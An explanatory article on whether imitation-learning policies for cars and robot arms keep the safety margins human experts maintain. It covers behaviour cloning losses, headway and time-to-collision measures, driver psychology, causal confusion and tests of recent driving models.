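# Whether imitation learners acquire the safety margins that human experts maintain

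## What imitation learners copy and what a safety margin is

Imitation learning methods train a machine on recordings of an expert at work, instead of giving it hand-written rules or a score to maximise. Engineers use them for self-driving cars and robot arms, where a skilled person can often show a task more easily than describe it. Experts at these tasks mostly stay well away from danger, so the recordings contain few dangerous situations. A machine trained on them might learn to keep its distance from danger, or it might learn only the movements experts make when no danger is near.

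A driver on a residential street slows from 13 m/s (47 km/h) to 8 m/s to pass a parked van that blocks the view of the pavement, then speeds up again. Nobody steps out. Slowing down here is ordinary good practice. Under the British Highway Code, in the chapter *Road users requiring extra care (204 to 225)*, drivers should pass parked vehicles slowly and carefully, especially ice cream vans, because children may run out. An engineer then trains a neural network on the recording to predict the pedal and steering commands from camera images and speed. The recording shows the driver slowing down, but no child appears in it and nothing in it records why the driver slowed.

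Slowing down was still useful. Suppose a child had stepped out 18 m ahead, the driver needed one second to react, and the car then braked at 7 m/s². From 8 m/s, the car would stop in under 13 m. From 13 m/s, it would travel 13 m before braking began and reach the child at about 10 m/s. At the higher speed, braking could no longer prevent a collision by the time the child came into view.

### From demonstration to policy

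A demonstration is a recording of what an expert observed and did while performing a task. A policy is the learned rule that turns observations into actions or into a planned path. The simplest way to learn a policy from demonstrations is behaviour cloning, which trains a model by supervised learning to predict the expert's action from the expert's observation. The textbook *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (2026) sets out the procedure: collect demonstrations, choose a model, choose a loss that measures how far the model's actions differ from the expert's, and adjust the model until the loss is small.

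For a policy that gives probabilities to actions, the usual loss is the negative log-likelihood of what the expert did. *Physical AI* (2026), a survey of robot learning, gives it in a form that also includes the task instruction and the history of observations. Without those, and for N recorded pairs of observation o and action a, it is

L(θ) = −(1/N) Σᵢ log π_θ(aᵢ | oᵢ)

Here θ is the network's adjustable weights, and π_θ(a | o) is the probability that the policy gives to action a on observation o. Training shifts probability towards the expert's actions. If the network outputs a single value for each control, the loss uses the error in that value instead of the logarithm. *Imitation Learning for Autonomous Driving in CARLA* (Kieto, 2026), a driving simulator study, used squared error for steering and a closely related error for throttle and brake. In the van example, the loss therefore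 compares the network's pedal value with the expert's. The van and the hidden pavement enter only as pixels from which the network has to predict that value.

Inverse reinforcement learning instead uses the demonstrations to infer a reward function that would explain the expert's behaviour, then looks for a policy that maximises that reward.

A cloned policy learns mostly from nominal conditions, the ordinary situations that make up most demonstrations and can leave few examples of anything else. Kieto's training set held about 3.3 hours of driving by the simulator's autopilot, cut into quarter-second windows. About 89% of the windows were straight driving, and only 2% included any braking.

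Once the policy is driving, its own actions determine what it observes next. If it brakes a little late for the van, it reaches a combination of speed and distance that the expert never recorded, and must choose its next action from there. The difference between the states the expert visited and those the learner visits is called distribution shift, and it can cause small errors to compound. One remedy is DAgger, in which an expert labels the states that the learner reaches.

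Distribution shift also explains why the same policy can look good or bad depending on the test. Open-loop evaluation compares a policy's plan with the recording without letting the plan change what happens next. If the policy would brake a second late for the van, the next frame still comes from the recording, where the human has already slowed down. This restores the expert's margin at every step, so the late braking appears only as one second of moderate pedal error. Closed-loop evaluation lets the policy's actions affect what happens next, in a simulator or on a road. In that test, the late braking leaves the car beside the van and going too fast. *Physical AI* makes the general point that low imitation error does not guarantee closed-loop success.

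### The margin

A safety margin is the distance, time or force that separates the present state from one in which nothing can prevent failure. Failure is often certain well before it happens. LaValle's *The region of inevitable collision* gives the example of a robotic vehicle travelling at 100 km/h, two metres from a large wall. The vehicle has not yet hit the wall, but no action can prevent the collision. *Inevitable collision states* (Fraichard and Asama, 2004) formally defines an inevitable collision state as one from which a collision eventually occurs whatever trajectory the system follows.

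The set of such states grows with speed. In LaValle's simplest case, a point of unit mass with a maximum braking force of one, the stopping distance from speed v is v²/2. For a car that brakes at a rate b, it is v²/(2b), so doubling the speed quadruples the distance at which hitting the wall becomes unavoidable. Slowing from 13 to 8 m/s beside the van cuts the braking distance from 12 m to under 5 m.

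Robot arms can pass the same kind of point without touching anything. Nakamura, Peters and Bajcsy (2025), in *Generalizing Safety Beyond Collision-Avoidance via Latent-Space Reachability Analysis*, describe an arm that lifts an open bag of sweets. If the arm yanks the bottom of the bag up too quickly, the sweets will spill however it slows down or turns the bag afterwards, even though none has spilled yet. Their mathematics, which comes from control theory, separates the two conditions with two functions of the state s. One is ℓ(s), which is negative when the system has failed and positive otherwise; for collisions it can simply be the distance to the obstacle. The other is V(s), which satisfies

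V(s) = min{ ℓ(s), maxₐ V(f(s, a)) }

where f(s, a) is the state that follows when the system takes action a in state s. To read the equation, start from the inside: find the action that leads to the state with the highest V, then take that value or the present ℓ, whichever is smaller. V(s) is therefore the closest approach to failure that still lies ahead if the system does its best from now on. Just after the yank, ℓ is positive and V is negative. The safety margin runs out where V crosses zero, although control engineers, a little confusingly, give the name "margin function" to ℓ.

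In traffic, whether a driver's best effort will be enough also depends on what other people do next, so any number for the margin requires an assumption about their behavior.

### Keeping, preparing, recovering

Maintaining a margin takes three abilities. Buffer-keeping means holding the margin at a chosen size while nothing is wrong, as when a driver keeps a steady gap on a motorway. A preparatory action, such as slowing for the van, comes before a hazard appears or becomes urgent. A recovery action restores a lost margin or brings the system back to familiar states, as when another car cuts in and the driver lets the gap open up again.

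A gripper holding a cup shows that a buffer, a preparatory action and a recovery action are separate things. *Physical AI* gives the grip on a wet cup as an example of behaviour that is hard to specify and that demonstrations can capture. In an illustrative case, a 0.4 kg cup weighs 3.9 N, and with a friction coefficient of 0.5, each of two fingers must press with at least 3.9 N to stop it sliding. An operator who presses with 6 N keeps a buffer of about 2 N. If the cup is wet and the coefficient falls to 0.3, the minimum rises to 6.5 N, and 6 N no longer holds it. Squeezing harder because the cup looks wet is a preparatory action, and tightening once it begins to slide is a recovery action. A policy cloned from demonstrations with dry cups could reproduce the 6 N grip exactly without taking either action when the cup is wet.

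Driving examples of the same gaps are easy to construct. A policy might keep a good following distance on the motorway but pass the van at full speed, since the van is not in its lane and no gap is closing. It might slow down for every van but, after a cut-in, stay 12 m behind the car that cut in for the rest of the journey, because no demonstration began that close. Or it might routinely tailgate but still brake and drop back whenever the car in front slows gently, in which case it recovers but maintains no meaningful buffer.

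### Time headway and time to collision

When one car follows another, the two main measures of safety margin both use the gap between the follower's front bumper and the leader's rear bumper.

Time headway = gap / own speed

Time to collision (TTC) = gap / (own speed − lead car's speed)

Time headway is the time the follower needs to reach the leader's current position. Regulators in several countries use it for recommendations and as a threshold for fines, according to *Criticality Metrics for Automated Driving* (2021), a review of such measures. Time to collision (TTC) is the time until the two cars touch if both keep their current speeds. *Assessing the Criticality of Longitudinal Driving Scenarios using Time Series Data* (2023) notes that TTC is valid only while the follower is faster than the leader, and that it doesn't account for acceleration or braking.

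| Gap | Own speed | Lead car's speed | Time headway | TTC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 45 m | 30 m/s | 30 m/s | 1.5 s | infinite |
| 45 m | 30 m/s | 25 m/s | 1.5 s | 9 s |
| 45 m | 30 m/s | 10 m/s | 1.5 s | 2.25 s |
| 12 m | 30 m/s | 30 m/s | 0.4 s | infinite |

A car travelling at 30 m/s (108 km/h), 45 m behind another, has a headway of 45/30 = 1.5 s. While the lead car holds the same speed, the closing speed is zero and TTC is infinite. If the lead car slows to 25 m/s, the closing speed is 5 m/s and TTC drops to 45/5 = 9 s. The headway at that moment is still 1.5 s, because it depends only on the gap and the following car's speed.

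With a gap of 12 m and equal speeds, the car is tailgating at a headway of 0.4 s, but its TTC is still infinite. The two measures differ because they are based on different assumptions about the leader. *Probabilistic Uncertainty-Aware Risk Spot Detector for Naturalistic Driving* (2023) explains that headway is the relevant time if the car in front suddenly stops, and TTC is the relevant time if both cars continue at their current speeds. It also puts the average human reaction time at about one second and recommends a longer headway.

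The recommendation follows from a short calculation. If both cars travel at speed v and can brake equally hard, their braking distances cancel, but the follower covers an extra v × t during its reaction time t. When both have stopped, the remaining gap is v × (headway − t). At 30 m/s with a one-second reaction, the 45 m gap leaves 15 m, while the 12 m gap is 18 m too short. With the shorter gap, if both cars brake at 8 m/s², the follower hits the leader two seconds after the leader starts to brake, even though TTC was infinite before the leader braked.

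As long as the lead car is moving forward, TTC is never shorter than headway, because the closing speed is less than the follower's speed. So a dangerously short TTC nearly always comes with a short headway, but many short headways come with a comfortable TTC. Mamdoohi, Zavareh and colleagues found this asymmetry when they compared the two indicators. TTC is infinite when both cars travel at the same speed, which makes it hard to average over a drive. Some studies, including *Understanding widely scattered traffic flows, the capacity drop, platoons, and times-to-collision*, therefore use its inverse, closing speed divided by gap, which is zero at equal speeds.

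### What would count as evidence

A close match between a policy's path and a human's is weak evidence that the policy keeps the human's safety margins. In *A human factors approach to validating driver models for interaction-aware automated vehicles*, Siebinga, Zgonnikov and Abbink (2021) distinguish the manoeuvre a driver makes from how the driver makes it, including the safety margins, and warn against using a single error score for both. A predicted path that hits a car in the next lane may be only a small sideways distance from the path the human took. A collision-free record can also mislead, because a car driving 12 m behind another at a steady speed will not hit it until the car in front brakes.

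If a policy has learned to keep a buffer, its closed-loop headway should resemble the expert's, even when the speed changes. A driver who keeps a 1.5 s headway leaves 45 m at 30 m/s and 22.5 m at 15 m/s. If a policy trained on that driver leaves 45 m at both speeds, it has learned a distance typical of the recordings rather than the driver's rule. Gaps that drift, or that shrink behind an unfamiliar kind of vehicle, would also be evidence that the policy hasn't learned to keep a buffer.

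Headway and TTC don't help with the van, because the gap to the child can't be measured until the child appears. *OnCue* (Ma, Song and colleagues, 2026) defines exposure as the moment when a hidden hazard first becomes visible, and the reaction window as the time from exposure to contact with a reference car. It then searches a library of 1,316 braking and steering manoeuvres for a safe one. The encounter is Reactive if a manoeuvre that begins at exposure is safe, and Anticipatory if the search finds a safe one only when it begins earlier, as though the van were transparent. If a child appears 10 m in front of a car doing 13 m/s, with no room to swerve, the encounter is Anticipatory, because even instant braking at 7 m/s² takes 12 m to stop the car.

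A policy that gets through Reactive encounters may just brake quickly. Getting through Anticipatory encounters is better evidence that it prepares, but a policy that always drives slowly would get through them too. It therefore helps to measure how far the car gets when the hazard is absent, as Ma and colleagues do. The cleanest comparison is between the same street with and without the van. A policy that prepares drives more slowly past the van, before anyone has appeared. If the policy drives at the same speed in both cases, it has not learned to prepare as the driver did.

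A test of recovery must start after the margin has been lost. For example, the car could start 12 m behind another, with both travelling at 30 m/s, to test whether it drops back. Regaining a 45 m gap means dropping back 33 m, which takes about 17 seconds at 2 m/s below the leader's speed. A policy that stays at 12 m has failed, but only the headway shows this, because TTC is infinite when the two speeds are equal. Recovery must also be possible from the starting state. No policy could save the sweets after the yank, so a spill there is no evidence either way.

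Isolated recoveries are weak evidence that a policy can recover systematically. Kieto reports that a cloned policy returned from large deviations in simulation, but does not claim systematic recovery without a controlled evaluation. This caution was warranted because the demonstrations began from randomised positions, up to 25 cm to one side and 3° off the heading, so the policy had already received some examples of an expert steering back to the lane.

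## How human experts keep margins and what their demonstrations record

Psychologists have tried since the 1930s to explain why a driver slows down for a parked van even when nobody has stepped out from behind it. Their explanations matter for imitation learning because in each one, the size of the margin depends on something a recording may leave out, such as how good the brakes are or what the driver thinks is behind the van.

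### Why people keep margins

Gibson and Crooks (1938), in *A theoretical field-analysis of automobile driving*, described two regions on the road ahead. The field of safe travel is the area the car can move through without hitting anything, and the minimum stopping zone is the stretch of road it needs to stop. On this account, drivers keep the ratio between the two roughly constant. A van that hides the pavement shortens the field, so the driver shortens the stopping zone by slowing down before anyone appears.

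Gibson and Crooks point out in a footnote that better brakes will not by themselves make driving safer, because the driver soon learns the new stopping zone and allows only the same relative margin as before. Suppose a car needs 20 m to stop and its driver keeps 40 m clear, a ratio of two. If new brakes cut the stopping distance to 15 m, a driver who keeps the same ratio will leave 30 m clear, and the spare distance will fall from 20 m to 15 m.

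In the 1970s, Näätänen and Summala's zero-risk theory replaced the ratio with a feeling. According to the theory, drivers want to arrive, often quickly, but they drive so that they feel no risk of an accident. A driver would then slow for the van only if it made them uneasy, and unease wears off. In *The zero-risk theory and overtaking decisions*, Summala and Näätänen describe how the threshold for fear shifts with experience, until driving is a habit and the driver "maintains too short safety margins". Ordinary driving does little to correct the habit because crashes are rare. *How you can reduce your risk* (2004), a chapter on traffic safety, gives the average driver a 0.1 chance of crashing per year, and so a better than even chance of driving for six and a half years, or over 100,000 km, without a crash.

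A later version of this idea, the "multiple comfort model" in *Towards understanding driving behaviour and safety efforts* (2005), treats the margin as one of several things that drivers keep within a comfortable range. Others include progress, rule following and the pleasure of driving. Drivers look for a state that is good enough on all of them, so they act when the margin leaves its range rather than trying to make it as large as possible.

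All of these theories are verbal. Engström, Wei and colleagues (2023), in *Resolving uncertainty on the fly*, built a simulated driver from active inference, a framework from computational neuroscience. At each moment the simulated driver considers many short plans and gives each a score:

G(π) = −E[log P(o)] − E[D_KL(Q(s | o, π) ‖ Q(s | π))]

Here π is a plan, o is the observations it would lead to, and s is the state of the world, including whether somebody is behind a parked bus. P(o) is high for observations the driver wants, such as a speed near the limit and no conflict, so the first term is low for plans that produce them. The second term subtracts the amount by which the plan's observations would change the driver's beliefs, Q, so the total is lower for plans that resolve uncertainty. This total is the plan's expected free energy, and the driver chooses a plan for which it is low.

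In the main test, the simulated car approaches the bus at 10 m/s. If the driver believes there is a 20% chance of a hidden pedestrian, the car slows down, then speeds up once the driver can see that nobody is there. If the driver puts the chance at 0%, the car passes the bus at nearly full speed. Engström and colleagues compare this second driver to a novice who has not yet learned how often people step out. When they also let the car move sideways, it moved left within its lane, which let the driver see behind the bus about a second earlier.

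In the model, a driver who thinks there may be a pedestrian does better to start slowing before finding out, because gentle braking is penalised less than hard braking. The model's preference over accelerations is a bell curve centred on zero with a standard deviation of 0.5 m/s², so the penalty for braking grows with the square of the deceleration. On this term, losing 4 m/s in one second of hard braking carries four times the total penalty of losing it over four seconds of gentle braking.

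The three accounts predict different behavior from a driver who has passed a thousand parked vans without a child stepping out. If the driver keeps a constant ratio, they still slow down, because the van still shortens the field. Under the zero-risk theory, the slowing fades. Under active inference, it depends on whether the driver still believes that a child could be there. The bus simulation isn't evidence for one account over the others, because it shows how a belief could produce slowing and involves no human drivers.

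Schumann, Engström and colleagues (2026), in *Active inference as a model of collision avoidance behavior in human drivers*, extended the model to emergencies and did compare it with people. Their simulated driver prefers to keep "sufficient safety margins" and avoids following so closely that a collision may become unavoidable. They therefore assume that people want margins and work out how people behave as a result.

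It also assumes that other road users will follow the rules until they visibly break them. With this assumption, the simulated driver, like human participants in a Canadian simulator study, often hit a car that turned right on red into its path without stopping. When Schumann and colleagues removed the assumption, the simulated driver avoided nearly all of these collisions but was unrealistically cautious in ordinary traffic. If people drive as the model does, their margins are large enough for traffic in which others mostly follow the rules, and a policy that copies them would have the same limit.

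### How large the margins are

*Quantifying drivers' comfort-zone and dread-zone boundaries* (Bärgman, Smith and Werneke, 2015) reports a test-track experiment in Sweden that measured how far drivers will let a margin shrink. The 22 drivers were employees of Autoliv and Volvo who had been driving for 31 years on average. Each chose whether to turn left in front of an oncoming car, a full-sized inflatable moving at 50 km/h, or wait and turn after it. The experimenters varied the gap to find the shortest one each driver would accept. They measured the margin as the time between one car leaving the area where the two paths crossed and the other car entering it.

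Drivers told to turn as they would on an ordinary trip left a median gap of 2.26 s. When the same drivers were told to imagine being very late for a job interview, the median fell to 1.50 s, and every driver with usable data left a shorter gap. Bärgman and colleagues interpret the first figure as the edge of the comfort zone and the second as the edge of a "dread zone", which drivers will not enter voluntarily even in a hurry. The point of no return lies beyond both. The absolute numbers may not carry over to public roads, because the inflatable car never braked and hitting it would have done little harm. The difference between the ordinary and hurried runs is more convincing, although the hurried runs always came second.

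Drivers also adjust their speed to how much they can see. In an early experiment by Senders and colleagues, which Engström and colleagues describe, drivers wore a helmet with a visor that repeatedly blocked their view. They drove more slowly when the blocked periods were longer. When the speed was fixed and drivers could choose when to look, they accepted shorter blocked periods at higher speeds. A later study by Pekkanen and colleagues found that drivers also accepted shorter blocked periods when the headway was shorter.

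Drivers get better at looking for hidden hazards with experience. Pradhan, Pollatsek and Fisher's *Comparison of Trained and Untrained Novice Drivers' Gaze Behavior* describes a simulator study with three groups of 24 drivers: learners aged 16 and 17, drivers aged 18 to 26, and drivers aged 60 to 75. In one scenario, a truck had stopped just before a pedestrian crossing and hid anyone crossing in front of it. A driver who recognised the risk would look to the right while passing the truck. The researchers never had anyone step out, because they did not want to make the drivers unusually alert. Across 14 scenarios, the learners showed signs of recognising the risk 35.1% of the time, the middle group 50.3% and the oldest group 66.2%. Even the oldest group therefore showed no sign of recognising the risk about a third of the time. The older groups were also more experienced, so the study can't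 fully separate the effects of age and experience.

In a second experiment, Pradhan and colleagues used a computer course to teach novice drivers where hazards might be hidden. The novices marked these places on overhead views of the road. In the simulator, trained novices looked at the risky places 53.2% of the time, compared with 29.6% for untrained ones. Where there was no reason to look right, trained novices did so only slightly more often than untrained ones, so most of the improvement came from knowing where to look. The course pointed out the hidden areas and explained what might come out of them, and a demonstration does neither.

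Drivers with this experience crash less often, though estimates of the drop vary widely. *HazAPP*, a trial protocol for teaching parents to instruct learners, puts the drop in teenage crashes at 40% after 18 months of driving. Pradhan and colleagues cite a fivefold drop within six months of getting a licence.

When people grip an object, their safety margin is the force they apply beyond the minimum needed to prevent slipping, as *Assessment of Hand Function Through the Coordination of Contact Forces* explains. Researchers can measure it directly in newtons. Johansson and Westling put it at 40–50% of the force at which the object slips, according to *Computational model of precision grip in Parkinson's disease*. For the 0.4 kg cup, which needs at least 3.9 N per finger, the grip would be 5.5 to 5.9 N per finger. The extra force protects against jolts from the arm's own movement and against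 sudden changes in the load.

This margin also varies between people and over time. In *Open-Source Instrumented Object to Study Dexterous Object Manipulation*, participants moved an object repeatedly while sensors recorded their grip. They used an average of 4.6 N more force than they needed, and this excess differed widely between people. Their grip often started at 10–12 N and fell to about 8 N by the end of a trial, and it also fell from one trial to the next. Participants may have been learning how little force the object required, or their hands may have been getting tired. Either way, a policy trained on people's first attempts would learn from larger margins than one trained on their later attempts.

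### What the recording holds

A vehicle's log records what the driver did in each of these situations, but not the possibility the driver was responding to. The two bus simulations had the same road and no pedestrian. Only the driver's belief differed, and it appears in the data as a difference in speed with no visible cause. Similarly, a log of the hurried turns in the left-turn experiment would show shorter gaps, but not that the driver was imagining a job interview.

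Sensors could record some of the missing information. An eye tracker would show the driver's glance towards the front of the truck, and force sensors would show how hard an operator squeezed the cup. An engineer would still have to infer what the driver was looking for. People also feel friction through their fingertips, so a recording made with cameras alone may show them gripping identical-looking cups differently.

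Recordings also contain few states near failure, and fewer still when the expert is more careful. The average driver has 0.1 crashes and drives 16,000 km a year, which is about one crash per 160,000 km, or per 3,200 hours at an average of 50 km/h. Recordings of average drivers would need to be about a thousand times longer than Kieto's 3.3 hours to contain one crash on average. Near misses are more common than crashes, but Schumann and colleagues still count the shortage of safety-critical behaviour in training data as a main obstacle to learning human collision avoidance from recordings alone.

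Drivers do recover from smaller disturbances. Bärgman and colleagues note from earlier work that drivers who have crossed the edge of their comfort zone try to get back as quickly as they safely can. A log may well include such a recovery after a cut-in, but it will rarely include a driver getting out of a situation with almost no time left.

Many data sets record ordinary motorists, whose margins may not be worth copying even though the demonstrators are called "experts". According to *Drivers overestimate stopping distances* (2026), from the British motoring organisation the AA, a third of drivers are unaware of or ignore the rule that they should stay two seconds behind the car in front. They don't do this because they think they can react instantly. On average, survey respondents estimated that a car at 20 mph travels 19 m before the driver starts braking, which amounts to a reaction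 time of about 2.1 seconds.

Experience teaches drivers where a pedestrian might be hidden but, if Summala and Näätänen are right, it also teaches them that following closely has no consequences. A policy that copied experienced drivers perfectly would tailgate as they do. Engineers could select more careful drivers, but Siebinga and colleagues warn that drivers who know they are being recorded may change their behaviour to suit the researchers. They therefore prefer data from drones and roadside cameras, which record the gaps between vehicles well but show even less of what the driver could see.

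### The same margin can protect the learner less

Suppose a policy trained only on careful drivers reproduced their headway exactly. It could still be less safe than they were if it reacted more slowly, because when both cars travel at the same speed and brake equally hard, the time to spare is the headway minus the delay before braking.

In a hypothetical example, an expert drives at 30 m/s, keeps a headway of 1.5 s and reacts in 1.0 s. The learner copies the headway, but its brakes take effect 1.6 s after the lead car starts braking.

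| Driver | Headway | Delay | Time to spare | Gap left after both stop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expert | 1.5 s | 1.0 s | 0.5 s | 15 m |
| Learner, copied headway | 1.5 s | 1.6 s | −0.1 s | none: 3 m too short |
| Learner, adjusted headway | 2.1 s | 1.6 s | 0.5 s | 15 m |

If both cars brake at 8 m/s², a learner that copies the expert's 45 m headway hits the stopped lead car at about 7 m/s. To be as well protected as the expert, it would have to follow at 63 m and so depart from the demonstrations.

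Imitation itself could produce a delay of 1.6 s. The expert's foot reaches the brake one second after the lead car starts to slow, so a policy trained to match the pedal at every moment is trained on a second of recordings in which the lead car is slowing and the correct output is not to brake. If the policy learns to wait that second too, and its cameras, computer and brakes add 0.6 s, the total is 1.6 s. A policy that learned to brake at the first sign of slowing would have a delay of only 0.6 s, and the copied headway would give it more protection than the expert had.

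Human delays also vary with the situation, so the single figure of 1.0 s doesn't fully describe them. In the studies that Schumann and colleagues used to check their model, people responded sooner when the gap was short or the lead car braked hard. In one simulated run at 15 m/s with a 1.5 s gap, the driver took 1.4 s to respond: 0.6 s to perceive the braking, 0.6 s to decide that the current plan no longer worked, and 0.2 s to move a foot to the brake. In more urgent runs, the total fell to about 1 s. A person who follows closely may partly make up for the short gap by responding faster, so a policy that copies the gap also needs to copy the faster response.

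Differences in braking can also use up the margin. If the expert's car brakes at 8 m/s² and the policy's heavier vehicle at only 6 m/s², the heavier vehicle needs an extra 19 m to stop from 30 m/s. Even if the policy reacts as quickly as the expert, the copied 45 m gap is then about 4 m too short. On Gibson and Crooks's account, a driver who moved to the heavier vehicle would learn its longer stopping zone and drop back, but demonstrations recorded in the lighter car contain no example of this adjustment for a cloned policy to learn from.

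A gripper's friction can differ from that of a human hand. A robot whose finger pads are more slippery than human skin could copy a person's grip force exactly and still drop a dry cup.

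## What the training loss rewards

The behaviour cloning loss has no term for the gap to the car ahead or for how close the system is to a state where failure is unavoidable. A policy can therefore match most of the expert's actions closely and still fail to keep the expert's safety margin.

### Errors towards danger and away from it

Suppose an expert always stops 2 m behind a stationary car, and a policy cloned from the expert stops in the same place on average, with normally distributed errors. Squared error adds 1 m² to the loss whether the policy stops 1 m too close or 1 m too far back. If the errors have a standard deviation of 1 m, the policy hits the car in about 2.3% of stops. With a standard deviation of 2 m, it hits the car in about 16%.

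The loss would be the same if the expert had stopped 4 m behind the car, because it depends only on the distance between the policy's stopping point and the expert's. With a standard deviation of 1 m, the policy would then hit the car about three times in 100,000 stops. The same average loss of 1 m² can therefore accompany a collision rate of 2.3% or 0.003%, depending on how far behind the car the expert stops, which the loss does not measure.

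*DriveDPO* (Shang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) objects that squared error, used as an imitation loss, penalises a plan equally for running ahead of the human's or lagging behind it. In emergency braking, running ahead may end in a rear-end collision, while lagging behind tends to be safe. In overtaking, a path very close to the human's can still leave the lane and cause a crash. The paper's remedy is to add safety scores to the training.

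Absolute error is symmetric, just as squared error is. The driving planner in *CARE-Drive* (2026) is trained on the average absolute error in position and heading over all points on its planned path. Before each pass through the data after the first, training doubles the relative weight of scenes where the planner's path scored worse than the human's on a driving benchmark. Within each scene, though, overshooting by a metre still adds as much to the loss as falling a metre short. *DRIFT* (2026) reports that a loss of this kind is only weakly sensitive to the edge of the road. Some planned points were slightly off the road until the developers added a separate penalty near the boundary.

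If an asymmetric loss penalized each metre too late nine times as much as each metre too early, a policy with 1 m errors would minimize its average loss by aiming 1.28 m short of the expert's stopping point. It would then hit the car in about 0.05% of stops instead of 2.3%. An engineer has to choose the factor of nine, because the demonstrations show where the expert stopped but not how much worse it would have been to stop late.

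A racing experiment in *Interleaved Projected Gradient Descent for Safe Imitation Learning* (Cao and Borrelli, 2026) suggests that violations of this sort can be unnecessary. Plain imitation broke the task's constraints in 15% of episodes. Alternating imitation with training steps that pulled the actions towards a safe set reduced this to 1% without making laps slower. However, Cao and Borrelli attribute the improvement to the different data their method collected during training, so the experiment doesn't isolate the effect of the loss.

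### Preparation fills few frames

Preparatory actions are also rare and mild. Suppose they make up 1% of the frames in a driving log, and in those frames the expert slows by 1 m/s² to pass something like the parked van. Suppose also that a policy predicts acceleration with a typical error of 0.5 m/s² in every frame, so its average squared error is 0.25. If the policy ignores the van and keeps its speed, it adds a squared error of 1 in 1% of the frames, which raises the average to 0.26. Reducing the error in the other 99% of frames from 0.50 to 0.49 m/s² would lower the average by about as much.

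A policy that misses a 7 m/s² emergency stop has a squared error of 49 per frame, 49 times the error for missing the gentle slowdown. If both kinds of frame were equally common, training would push the policy much harder to brake in emergencies than to slow down in advance.

Even though the van is rare, the loss is still lowest when the policy learns to slow down for it, and with enough training a large network may well do so. However, engineers usually decide when to stop training, or which version of a policy to use, by the average error on recordings held back for testing. Other differences between the versions can easily hide a difference of 4%.

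More driving of the same kind leaves the share at 1%. Codevilla, López and colleagues (2019), in *Exploring the Limitations of Behavior Cloning for Autonomous Driving*, trained policies on 2, 10, 50 and 100 hours of simulated driving and got most of their best results with 10 hours. They argue that the recordings gained variety too slowly relative to the amount of ordinary driving. All of their recordings came from one small simulated town, so performance might not level off so early with a larger log from many cities.

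Jeon, Kim and colleagues (2026) also found a plateau in a later study with real recordings, *What Probing Reveals about Autonomous Driving*. They trained cloned policies on up to about 80,000 scenes, but the improvement flattened out at around 20,000. They also trained simple classifiers to predict, from the networks' internal activity, where nearby vehicles would be a few seconds later. More data improved these predictions mainly for simple movements such as driving straight. In near-collisions, information about the relevant vehicle appeared too late. A policy that detects a hazard late has little chance to prepare for it, even if it has learned to slow down.

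### Braking for the wrong reason

A policy can also predict the expert's action from something that correlates with it but doesn't cause it, which researchers call causal confusion. *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* (de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine, 2019) gives the example of a car with a dashboard light that comes on whenever the driver brakes. A network that sees the dashboard can predict braking from the light without using the pedestrian in front of the car. It does well on recordings, but when it drives the car, it fails to brake because the light comes on only after it brakes. If the dashboard is covered, the network has to predict braking from the pedestrian.

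De Haan and colleagues tested the idea by adding the expert's previous action to the policy's input. In the video game Pong, they drew it as a small number on the screen. The policy with this number predicted held-out demonstrations better than the one without it, but scored lower when it played. On other tasks, policies with the added information needed many more demonstrations to match those without it, or never matched them.

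De Haan and colleagues found the same pattern in earlier driving results by Wang and colleagues, who compared a policy that saw the car's past positions with one that didn't. The policy with the history had lower prediction error on held-out data (a perplexity of 0.83, compared with 0.99). But on the simulated road it covered about half as much distance as the other policy and averaged 6.5 collisions, compared with 3.4. Although collision counts varied a lot, the difference is in the same direction as in the experiments where de Haan and colleagues planted the misleading clue themselves.

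A car's own speed can serve as such a clue. In driving recordings, a stationary car nearly always stays still in the next frame. Codevilla and colleagues found that their policies learned this association and sometimes failed to start moving, which they named the inertia problem. The share of episodes with this failure increased with the amount of training data. Training the network to also estimate the car's speed from the image made the problem less common but did not eliminate it. At 13 m/s, the same association keeps the car moving, which is more dangerous than failing to start.

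*Fighting Copycat Agents in Behavioral Cloning from Observation Histories* (Wen, Lin et al., 2020) studies the most common version, the "copycat problem", in which a policy infers the expert's last action from recent observations and repeats it. At a traffic light, such a policy is wrong in only one frame, when the light turns green and the driver moves off, but if it were driving on its own it would wait at the light forever.

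The slowdown for the parked van has the same structure. At ten frames per second, slowing from 13 to 8 m/s at 1 m/s² takes 50 frames. A copycat policy is wrong only when the slowing begins and when it ends. Only the first error matters for the margin, because once the policy is driving, it copies its own last action and never starts to slow down.

Wen and colleagues looked for copying of past actions in six simulated control tasks. For each task, they trained a small network to predict the next action from the previous nine. In all six, the clones' actions were easier to predict than the experts'. For a one-legged hopping robot, the clone's prediction error was about one-eighth of the expert's. The more predictable a clone was relative to its expert, the worse it tended to perform. They expect copying when the expert's actions change slowly and the observations reveal past actions. Both conditions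 hold for a driver keeping a steady gap.

### Whether newer models still do this

Newer policies for robot arms have less trouble with copying past actions, and some rely on them too little. Many are diffusion policies, which start from random values and refine them step by step into a sequence of actions. Torne, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Long-Context Diffusion Policies via Past-Token Prediction*, measured how well one action predicted the next. Older policies that output a single predicted value relied on past actions more than the experts did. In diffusion policies, the link between successive actions was 10 to 100 times weaker than in the demonstrations.

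In *Training and Evaluating Diffusion Policies with Long Context Lengths*, Agarwal, Wei and colleagues (2026) trained close to 200 policies and found that a long history did much less harm than earlier work had suggested. With a suitable network, the gap between short and long histories shrank as they added demonstrations. Another common network design failed badly on some of the same tasks. They measured whether the robot completed the task, so their results don't show whether it stayed as far from failure as the expert did.

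In *BPP*, Sobol Mark, Liang and colleagues (2026) had a robot policy enter a seven-digit password, which required it to keep track of how many buttons it had pressed. Training the network to report this count explicitly made its counts more accurate on unseen expert recordings. But on the policy's own runs, accuracy fell from 86% to 18% and the success rate from 56% to 19%. The extra training had strengthened the network's reliance on clues that held only while an expert was in control. Training policies to predict longer sequences of actions reduced the problem but didn't remove it.

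The evidence for large driving models is less encouraging. *Perceives but Doesn't Brake* (Cercola, Luo and colleagues, 2026) tested Alpamayo-1.5, which takes in camera images and the car's recent motion, writes out its reasoning and then plans a path. In simulated scenes with a stationary obstacle in the lane, 58.1% of its planned paths hit the obstacle. A simple classifier could detect obstacles almost perfectly from the model's internal representation of the images. When Cercola and colleagues steered the path generator with the obstacle's exact position, the collision rate dropped to 14.5%, and in nearly all the remaining cases the obstacle was too close for the car to stop. The model could therefore represent the obstacle and plan a stop, but the obstacle had too little influence on the plan.

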